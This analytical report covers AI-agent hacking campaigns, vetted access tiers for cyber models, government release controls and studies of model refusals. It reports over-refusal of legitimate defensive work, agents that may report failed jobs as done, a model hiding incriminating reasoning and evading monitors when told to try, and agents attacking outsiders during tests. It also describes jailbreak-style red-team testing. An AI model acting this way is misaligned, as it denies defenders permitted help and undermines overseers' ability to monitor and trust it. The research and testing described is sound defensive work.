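*Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes Cairn as a general problem-solving system that people can use for penetration testing, rather than strictly a testing tool. Cairn's developer has said that it "was not designed for hacking attacks". Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the cybersecurity company NorForge, found both testers and criminals using it for break-ins. In October 2026 he searched the internet for Cairn control panels that anyone could open and identified more than 20 that were probably malicious.

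He also found many open panels that seemed to belong to legitimate red teams. An open panel can reveal the targets, the weaknesses the agents have found and the passwords they have collected. A criminal who finds a tester's open panel can therefore skip much of the work of attacking the client's network.

Fourteen of the malicious panels belonged to one Chinese-speaking operation. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) identified its victims, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Reuters reports that the campaign began on 25 September, that its agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites by mid-October, and that a successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. A hundred intrusions at that pace add up to 2,300 hours, more than a year of eight-hour working days. The operator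 needed about three weeks because the agents worked on many sites at once and through the night.

The harm is much less certain than the number of break-ins. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took. Deere said it had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". SharkNinja said the affected site was separate from its other systems and held only product support information, and Cummins was investigating a site that a supplier ran for it. Breaking into websites like these gives an attacker much less access than controlling a company's internal network would.

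The damage may come later, however. Fagerland thinks the operation wanted lasting access to online shops and payment systems so that it could make money from them. Another Cairn user he watched had already stolen a large amount of credit card data. In September, the security company Gambit documented a separate series of agent-run attacks that breached 25 companies and took at least 600,000 card records.

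### What the $50 covers

Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or roughly $50 for each successful break-in. That figure includes the failures:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

Spread over 1,200 sites, $5,000 comes to about $4.17 per attempt. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives a similar figure of around $5 per project. About one attempt in twelve succeeded, so each breached site cost about $50.

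The estimate covers only AI use, not the servers, the time spent setting up 14 panels or the work of turning access into money. If the servers cost $1,000 and the operator put in 100 hours that he could have sold for $30 each, the total including AI use would be $9,000, or $90 per break-in. The cost could also be lower than $50 per break-in if the operator used somebody else's account, as the intruder in the OALABS case did.

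Under any of these assumptions, even low-value sites can be worth attacking, as Shao warned of smaller companies. The operator would recover the AI fees if the average breached site brought in more than $50.

The low price also depends on the choice of targets. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168, about 40 times the average attempt in this campaign. The comparison is rough because the models differ in price, but an operator who spends $4 on a site and moves on is looking for easy targets.

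### Was the Cairn operator a novice?

Nobody knows how skilled the people running the agents were. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters that some of the techniques were "not script kiddie stuff", but he was describing what the agents did. In one intrusion, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and got in through one of them after hours of trial and error.

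The evidence about the person behind them is mixed. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The operation fed tasks to its panels automatically, which suggests someone who could program or get an AI to do it. Leaving the panels open suggests carelessness. It isn't clear whether only one person was involved, since Reuters describes a single hacker and Fagerland at times refers to a group.

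The OALABS case is therefore the better evidence that agents help unskilled people, and the Cairn campaign the better evidence about scale. Together, they don't show that a beginner breached 100 companies.

### Real victims but no control group

One objection to experiments on practice networks is that their designers make sure the task can be solved, which nobody does for a real target. Both cases answer this objection, because the agents got into real companies' websites.

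Neither case shows what the same people would have done without AI. Criminals have long used ordinary programs to check thousands of sites for known weaknesses. If the Cairn operator could have broken into 2% of the 1,200 sites with such a program, that would have been 24 break-ins, and AI added at least 76. If the program would have worked on 7%, or 84 sites, AI may have added as few as 16. These percentages are invented, but the records from the panels could help investigators estimate the real one. They could check how many of the weaknesses a conventional scanner would have found and how many had ready-made attack programs.

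The same check would be useful for the 14 companies in the OALABS case, though the answer would also depend on the man's own knowledge and skill, since a free tool is of little help to somebody who doesn't know it exists or can't get it to run. Without an agent, he might have breached no companies, or he might have spent a few weeks learning older tools and breached five. A randomised trial can estimate how much difference an agent makes for a group of volunteers, but nobody can estimate it for one criminal after the event.

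OALABS also doesn't report how many companies its intruder tried and failed to enter, so his success rate is unknown. The total number of attempted targets is available for the Cairn campaign.

### From advice to a ready-made agent

The difference between an adviser and an agent is easier to see with these cases beside RAND's trial.

| | RAND's volunteers | The OALABS intruder | The Cairn operator |
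|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Gave advice in a chat | Carried out requests on a computer | Ran several agents towards a goal |
| What the person did | Every step of the attack | Gave short instructions, session by session | Set up the panels and supplied tasks |
| Result | Almost nobody finished the harder exercises | At least 14 companies breached | Over 100 companies' sites breached |

The models, targets and time available all differed, so the results are not a fair comparison. A volunteer with eight hours and a fixed exercise couldn't switch to an easier one. But the middle row helps explain why poor results with chatbots did not carry over to agents. The man in the OALABS case didn't have to carry out advice himself and mostly needed to know what he wanted.

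That may have stopped being enough once the break-ins were done. Agents carried those out successfully, but when he asked how to profit from the stolen data, he got a list of suggestions, and the records show no payment. He is only one man, and he may have been paid later or elsewhere. Still, extortion and fraud require dealing with victims, buyers or banks, and a program running on a server can't easily take over all of that.

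A platform such as Cairn also saves the user from having to start each session or carry findings between agents. Somebody still has to install it and keep it running, which may put off complete beginners. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, lists 154 open-source systems for running AI attacks and tracks which ones attackers have used. If Cairn were withdrawn, its criminal users would therefore probably switch to another system, much as pressure on Cobalt Strike led some criminals to move to other tools.

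### Evidence that AI makes attacks worse

Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, told a conference in Dublin on 11 November 2026 that the data don't support claims that AI makes attackers "better, faster and stronger". Coker (2026) reports her evidence in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*. Proofpoint often finds AI-written malware that doesn't work or does something quite different from what the comments in its code describe. A group that specialises in email fraud used to send convincing messages, but since it adopted AI its messages often don't match their subject lines or attachments, and some are blank. Its fake websites now resemble one another, which makes them easier to recognise.

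Larson also described attackers who used language models to write code for a set of browser flaws found in August. The code often malfunctioned and made so much noise that defenders could easily spot it. She concluded that AI is a productivity tool, "only as good as its operator", and that defence remains the same.

Larson's argument, like the two intrusion cases, lacks a comparison group. Coker's article gives no failure rates for AI-written or human-written attacks, and bad malware was common before language models. A worse email also doesn't prove that the group now has fewer victims, since it may be sending many more emails.

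Most of her examples also involve a person using what a model wrote, apparently without much checking. An agent can run its own code, see that it has failed and try again. When Choi and colleagues used ordinary public reports, these retries roughly doubled the share of steps that ran. Criminals who send out a model's first attempt may therefore get poor results from a model that would do much better as an agent.

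"Only as good as its operator" is therefore too strong, because in the OALABS case the agent supplied technical knowledge that the operator seems to have lacked. CircleID's *Cyberattackers Are Using AI Across More of the Kill Chain* summarises Anthropic's view that agents reduce the expertise and resources needed for sophisticated attacks, which is nearly the opposite of Larson's view.

However, Larson is right about the carelessness. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) describes a third campaign that was discovered because the AI system accidentally exposed the attacker's files. Blunders exposed all three sets of attackers, so careful ones are probably missing from the public record. The blunders mainly hurt the attackers, since the man who gave Claude his CV had still broken into 14 companies.

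### More attacks without better ones

Larson accepts that AI has made campaigns faster and larger, and that attackers can exploit known weaknesses more easily. Underhill (2026), in *AI Cyberattacks*, similarly reported in August that intruders were using AI to speed up their work, steal passwords and pick out valuable targets, all of which they had done before. The disagreement is partly about whether this is a significant change if the attacks are no more sophisticated.

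Attacks that succeed less often can still produce more victims when the attacker doesn't mind who the victims are. Suppose a skilled team attacks 20 companies by hand and gets into eight of them, or 40%. The Cairn agents succeeded at only about 8% of their targets, but with 1,200 targets they had more than twelve times as many victims. An assessment of the average attack would show only the lower success rate.

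A particular company's risk doesn't rise in the same way, because some sites probably have a weakness that these agents can find and others don't. Repeating a failed search on a well-maintained site therefore adds little to its risk. If every attempt instead had an independent 8% chance of success, 30 attempts on one site would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. A higher volume of attacks mainly endangers organisations that used to escape because nobody had time to attack them. In the campaign CybersecAsia describes, the agent scanned more than 460 targets and breached at least three, which suggests that most targets can survive an attack of this kind.

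Even failed attacks take up defenders' time if people have to investigate them. For example, a security team that can examine 20 alerts a day will find a real intrusion if it receives only 20 alerts and one of them comes from the intruder. If agents add 180 failed attempts that each set off an alert, and the team can't tell which alerts matter, it has only a 10% chance of examining the right one that day. Noisy attacks are easy to detect individually, but many of them together can hide a quieter one. Defenders can also use AI to sort alerts, as Hugging Face did with its 17,000 recorded events, so whether attackers can hide intrusions this way depends on whether defenders automate their work as quickly as attackers do.

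Published cases are increasing, but they are a poor measure of the volume of attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a tracker that Miessler runs, lists 80 AI-assisted attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI itself did a substantial part of the attack work in 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). According to the site, the list includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up. It also counts operations rather than victims, so a campaign with 100 victims adds no more to the total than a single fraudulent phone call.

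More break-ins may not cause proportionally more harm. An attacker with access to 100 online shops may have time to steal from only ten. Access to the other 90 would help mainly by letting the attacker choose the most valuable targets or sell access to other criminals. If agents keep making entry easier while extortion and fraud still take human effort, the number of people willing to do that work will limit the damage. The 600,000 stolen card records show that this limit can still be high.

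## Vetted access to cyber models: OpenAI's tiers and their rivals

A penetration tester and a thief may ask a language model for the same attack on the same hospital, and the model's maker usually can't tell which of them has the hospital's permission. One response is vetted access, in which the company checks a user's identity or purpose, then gives approved users a model that refuses less or can do more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran such schemes in 2026, and the US government intervened in decisions about who could use the most capable models.

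### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber early in 2026. In April it added levels that gave users more powerful tools if they passed stricter verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The next month it offered a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to some defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that training mainly made this model more willing to help with security work, not more skilled at it.

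In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By late November, OpenAI's rules were as follows.

| Access | Who can apply | Models that refuse less | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | None | Code review, patching, planning defences |
| Blue | Individuals and organisations | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier general models | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes |
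| Red | Organisations | Specialised cyber models and general models, including Astra | Penetration testing, red teaming, developing and testing exploits |

Separate filters screen an ordinary user's requests, and the model itself may also refuse them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that the Blue tier removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's main general model. Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks. OpenAI compared the two on requests for advanced attack work.

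| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model still refused them. The test didn't cover ordinary defence, so the 2.0% doesn't show how useful Blue is for that. It also measured whether a model would respond, not whether its answer worked.

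The two models are closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working attacks in one test, but Sol did better in a harder test of the same kind and in another that included writing vulnerability reports. For a red team, the main benefit of Red is therefore that the model will carry out the work instead of refusing it.

### How a red team gets access

A five-person company hired to test a hospital's network would need Red, because Blue isn't meant for penetration testing. In August OpenAI said approved individuals could use either tier. By late November, however, individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had Red as an exception. A freelance tester with the same skills and client would therefore have no normal way to get Red.

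OpenAI may ask a company applying for access what security work it does, how it plans to use the models, which account it will use and why OpenAI should trust it. The decision depends on the company's identity, risk, intended use and how much it could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

After approval, an administrator has to switch on access for particular staff or projects. The testers can then use GPT-5.6-Cyber. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a successor, which requires separate approval. OpenAI trained it to stay within the limits researchers set.

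The company also needs the hospital's permission. OpenAI allows tests only on systems that the user owns or has explicit authority to test, and makes the customer responsible for staying within that authority. Its published application questions cover the applicant and the intended work but don't mention proof of consent from each future client. A company can therefore be approved as a credible tester without showing that a particular attack is legal.

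The company can't let the hospital's staff use its Daybreak access. Security firms that want to build the models into client services can join a separate partner programme, whose members include NCC Group and SpecterOps. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the partner keeps control of the model, agrees the limits of each engagement with the client and reviews the findings. A hospital can benefit this way without being vetted itself.

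Even Red users sometimes get refusals. A team can ask OpenAI's support staff to investigate a refusal, but a delay during a three-day test could use up much of the time the client has paid for.

### Monitoring and losing access

OpenAI says it monitors Daybreak users but publishes little about what it looks for. Its security requirements are more specific. An individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

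OpenAI has agreed not to retain some business customers' data, which could make misuse harder to investigate. These customers must set up a system called Private Safety Processing before they use GPT-6 Cyber through that interface. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) compares this system to an Anthropic product that looks for misuse while customers control how their data is stored and reviewed.

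Individuals lose access if they turn off the required security settings or no longer have a suitable key or plan. To regain it, they must correct the problem and go through review again. Support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. Withholding the reasons makes it harder for impostors to learn what to fake, but it also leaves honest researchers unable to correct a mistake.

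After finding a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue users, apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI hasn't said how many people the fault affected, or whether it let in anyone who should have been rejected.

### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

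- without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them
- given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached this level. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the lower "High" threshold. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's use in training and testing.

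On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "Critical" rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of building attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks on both.

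Two days later OpenAI released Astra to the public. The "Critical" rating had delayed the release and led to stronger safeguards, but it didn't restrict the model to vetted users. Ordinary customers got a version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each of ten attempts independently had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses filters, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and monitors Astra's reasoning and actions so that it can stop a task. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes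 evade monitors when told to try.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI promised to extend this access to Blue users later, but by late November Astra still refused as much for them as for the general public. Only Red users had a more permissive version.

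### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic was more restrictive at first. In April, through Project Glasswing, it gave about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available.

By September Anthropic was offering two new models with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was available only through Anthropic's trusted access programmes, for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Claude Fable 5.1 was generally available, and The Hacker News reports that users could look for software flaws with it. Anthropic expected to redirect some riskier requests, such as those for penetration testing, to its Opus models. A tester without special access might therefore still get help from an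 Opus model.

Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber the same month through its Fairwind Program, which gives early access to governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and other priority defenders. Google says it prioritized fixing flaws over exploiting them when developing the model. That priority makes the model less suitable for red teams that must prove an attack works. It only partly reduces the risk of misuse, because Google also says the model is excellent at finding flaws, and intruders need to find them too.

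| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model, autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Mythos 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |
| Who can use it | Red organisations with separate approval | Members of trusted access programmes | Selected cloud customers, government agencies and security partners |
| Help for everyone else | General models with standard safeguards | Fable 5.1, with some tasks redirected | Not part of the Fairwind announcement |
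| Published size of programme | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces (September) | About 40 organisations (April) | More than 650 partners (September) |

The sizes are only roughly comparable. OpenAI's figure covers both Blue and Red and may count one company's workspaces separately. A single Google partner may protect thousands of customers. Anthropic's figure is five months older than the others and covers only Mythos Preview.

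OpenAI publishes far more detail than its rivals about who qualifies for access and how users lose it, so comparing the written rules favours OpenAI. Anthropic and Google may check applicants just as carefully.

### The US government's part in 2026

*The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that committed the US government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay". In July the White House also started the Gold Eagle Initiative, in which government and industry cooperate on cyber defence.

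The US government was also restricting releases. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to its text, the order didn't create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

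Lawfare's title calls this a "de facto" licensing system, which seems fair for June. A company that must withdraw a product until officials allow it back has little choice about cooperating. Any security team that relied on those two models also lost access to them for 19 days.

The models' hacking ability is a likely motive for the government's action, since Anthropic had called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for wide release only two months before. But the sequence of events doesn't establish that this was the stated reason for either restriction. Export controls are a general way to keep technology from foreign users, so their use doesn't show which ability worried officials. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing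 Framework* (2026).

The reason for Astra's delay is much clearer. OpenAI imposed that delay itself and said it was because of the model's cyber capability.

### How long a head start could last

The main argument for vetted access is that defenders can use a powerful model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint published in October, calls this brief period a "defender's window". It recommends that governments require AI developers, model hosts, companies that build products on the models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also recommends that governments encourage investment in cybersecurity and strengthen public institutions.

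The blueprint recognises that access to AI won't be enough while organisations run insecure software and spend too little on maintenance. Its proposed duties would apply to a company that hosts open-weight models, but a criminal who runs one on a private machine would ignore those duties.

Nobody knows how long the window will last. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says most assessments suggest that China either already has models with similar abilities or will develop them in slightly less than a year. Saxe's *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) puts open-weight models only a few months behind the best closed ones.

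An organisation benefits only if it finds a flaw and installs the repair before the window closes:

time left to search = length of the window − time to get access − time to repair.

Suppose the window lasts 120 days. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix the most critical flaws, which leaves 77 days for finding them. If approval takes a month, only 47 are left. Slow approval could therefore waste much of the advantage vetting is supposed to provide. OpenAI hasn't published how long its decisions take.

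The head start also doesn't help against attacks that don't need the best models. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that "even capable mid-tier systems" can give malicious groups a useful advantage. Finding more flaws doesn't help organisations that are slow to fix known ones, either.

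Saxe argues instead that closed models' cyber abilities should be widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He says defenders far outnumber attackers, control the software under attack and can check it before release. Skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they choose, so they have less to gain from AI. He also thinks they are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams would watch and block them.

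His argument is strongest for skilled attackers. But the accounts Anthropic banned and the OALABS case show that many attackers use monitored models. Giving everyone a more permissive model would help people like the OALABS intruder most, since he couldn't already break into any company he chose.

There is still little evidence that defenders benefit. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber helped its researchers find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, each of which could give an intruder greater control. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, an OpenAI business partner, says the model took under a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI hasn't published how many flaws Daybreak users have repaired, so outsiders can't tell how much vetted access has improved security.

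### Defenders who are left out

Ondrejka argues that access rules bind only defenders, who have to wait for approvals and audits while attackers use stolen accounts and whatever software works. His main example is the refusals that Hugging Face's staff encountered while investigating the attack on their company. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which makes AI software for the military, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in the access rules.

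Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Blue is now meant for the kind of incident response Hugging Face needed. But an organisation that applies only after a break-in may get approval too late, so those that expect to need access should apply beforehand.

Vetting is bound to exclude some honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them criminals, and the checks reject 95% of the criminals and 20% of everyone else. The checks would stop 95 criminals and let in five, but they would also turn away 1,980 honest people, about 21 for every criminal stopped. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the 95 would have done and how much useful work the 1,980 would have done. OpenAI gives no figures for applications or rejections, so nobody outside the company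 can calculate the real ratio.

Independent researchers are probably at the greatest disadvantage. They can't normally apply for Red, and some live where Daybreak isn't available. A well-known security company can also show more easily than a newcomer that its work will help others. Independent researchers who find flaws in other people's software may do a lot for security even if no organisation vouches for them.

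Small organisations may lack the staff and money to use a model even if OpenAI approves them. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water systems, electricity suppliers, local governments and similar bodies. The company aimed for recipients to use the subsidised access within six months. The stated value of that access depends on OpenAI's own prices, and the $1 billion figure doesn't indicate how many systems will become more secure.

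Security companies can also use the models on behalf of small clients. TechInformed points out that this shifts more of the risk of poor oversight onto those companies. One provider may have access to the networks of hundreds of schools and clinics, so a single dishonest employee or stolen account could endanger all of them.

### Stolen accounts and careless customers

Ondrejka concedes that verification doesn't remove the danger, because an intruder can steal an approved user's credentials. A stolen Red account would be more valuable than the Claude installation that the OALABS intruder copied, because Red's models comply with far more requests.

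Wider access increases this risk. If each approved organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of having an account stolen, a programme with 40 organisations has about an 18% chance of at least one theft in a year. With 2,000 organisations, at least one theft is almost certain, and the expected number is ten. But the larger programme also gives 50 times as many organisations a chance to repair their systems. The balance depends partly on how much a thief can do before OpenAI notices, and OpenAI hasn't said how often people have misused Daybreak or how quickly it caught them.

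Physical keys make a stolen password much less useful. They offer less protection if an intruder controls a computer where an approved tester has already signed in, or if the tester is the criminal. GPT-6 Cyber's list of approved network addresses helps against thieves who connect from elsewhere, but not against an insider.

The customer therefore needs controls of its own. Kale (2026) writes in *The waitlist is not the control* that "vendor admission is not enterprise readiness for cyber AI." A company can pass every check and still give the model to too many employees, or run it on a machine from which it can reach other people's systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI would all have passed any reasonable vetting, yet agents attacked outsiders during tests at all three.

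OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so a customer must choose which staff and projects get it. OpenAI advises customers to isolate agents and state the agents' targets, which resembles Anthropic's rules for outside testers, and it recommends human oversight for riskier work. It also offers automatic review, which checks any action that needs special permission before the action runs and can block destructive ones. In August OpenAI was only "strongly encouraging" customers to use this review.

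Encouragement seems too weak for Red. OpenAI could require each project to have a fixed list of authorised targets and block the agent from contacting anything else. A red team would lose some time whenever a client added a system to the test, but it would be much harder for an employee with a grudge or an agent that misread its instructions to attack somebody who had never agreed to take part.

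## Refusals and open-weight models: Moonshot's filtered release

Identity checks give a company information that a request doesn't contain, but most people who ask a model about security have never gone through one. With only their words to go on, the model can mistakenly help an attacker or refuse a defender. A company that runs its own model can correct these mistakes as it finds them, but it loses most of that control when it publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the danger beforehand by removing material about cyberattacks from a model's training data.

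### The same words from a tester and a thief

A request to scan a private codebase for common weaknesses could be routine testing or the first step in a break-in. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that nobody can reliably work out a person's intent from the request alone. Asking for the purpose doesn't help much, because an attacker can lie. They also found that three leading models refused a set of actions after one introduction but carried out the same actions after a different one.

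Suppose 1,000 people send the same request, of whom 990 are defenders and 10 are attackers. A model that sees only the text has to treat them all alike. Helping does more good than harm only if the harm done by the average attacker is less than 99 times the benefit to the average defender. That is almost certainly true of an explanation of how to check a network for open connections, but it may well not be true of a working attack on hospital equipment.

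Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by its technical content, using five criteria: how much of an attack the model would perform, how much harm could follow, how much expertise the answer contains, how useful it is for defence and how often legitimate users ask for it. Scanning code for flaws contributes little to an attack, writing a program that exploits them contributes more, and finding outside targets and running the program against them is nearly the whole attack. This approach would make decisions more consistent, but a tester and a thief would still get the same answer to the same request. An attacker can also split a job into requests that each seem minor, so Linder and colleagues say companies need other controls that check requests in combination.

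### How often models helped

In September 2026, Scale AI gave six models 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. People wrote the requests, which covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). Another language model judged the answers and recorded a violation when an answer was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

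The leading open-weight model committed a violation in 44% of the 1,849 requests. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

The gap is large, but it measures how often the models comply more than how dangerous their answers are, since an answer can be specific enough to act on and still not work. Each request was also a single message, although Scale itself advises testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, with experts judging the result. A model that refused every request would have scored 0%, the best possible result, so a low score doesn't show that a model can recognise a legitimate request.

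Scale's wider method is meant to address that last problem by scoring the request and the answer separately. Graders score the request before seeing the answer, because a harmless or dangerous answer can sway their judgment of the user's intent. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. A user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has to find a target. The two scores together determine how serious the problem is. Providing a working scanner is a medium problem if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

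This is a sensible way to stop one judgement from influencing the other, but the first score still depends on what the user chose to write. Scale ignores claims such as "I am a penetration tester" and scores what the person asks for. A hired tester may have to name the client's systems, while a criminal can say that the code is his own, so the tester's request could be scored as more dangerous.

Scale sells this kind of testing to AI companies, other businesses and governments, so it benefits if they believe they need it. Its customers include frontier AI developers, whose closed models did best. A replication by someone without those customers would be more persuasive, though these business ties are not evidence that the figures are wrong.

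### How often models refused defenders

Another team at Scale measured the opposite mistake, refusing legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend working systems against professional red teams. All of the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 291 of them (12.2%), counting vague answers that avoided usable detail as refusals.

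Refusal rates varied widely by task. Models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system, which means closing off its weaknesses, and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They never refused to help read logs. A person who is refused can do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail and even report the job as done. If refusals were independent, an agent that had to analyse one piece of malware and then harden one system would get through both steps without a refusal only about 37% of the time.

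Campbell and colleagues found that a request's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than its keywords did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, meaning scored 0.83, while keywords and claims of authorisation together scored 0.57. The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Judging from these rates, only about 5% of the requests contained such words, so nearly nine in ten refusals had some other cause.

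Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove those mentions, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the mentions probably caused some of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. Some distrust is reasonable, because anyone can claim to have permission, but it means that defenders are refused more often when they are open about what they are doing.

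The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, so its rates don't describe current models. But refusals still held up participants in RAND's trial in 2025 and Hugging Face's investigators in 2026. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* describes how each refusal during a live incident sends an analyst back to manual work. The Talos team, which belongs to a company that sells security products, adds that attackers don't face this penalty. That is true of attackers with unrestricted models, but not of the many who use commercial ones.

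### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3, its earlier open-weight model, with much more training. A large part of the added training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot used tasks from hundreds of fields.

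The model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training grew. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning exercises. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

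Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the software's built-in protections on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for the older Kimi K3 and for a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

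| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Few companies publish a comparison like this. It gives a fairly direct estimate of the filter's effect, provided the filter was the only difference between the two versions.

### What the filter achieved

The filter doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's gain over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Maier makes a similar criticism, pointing out that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download.

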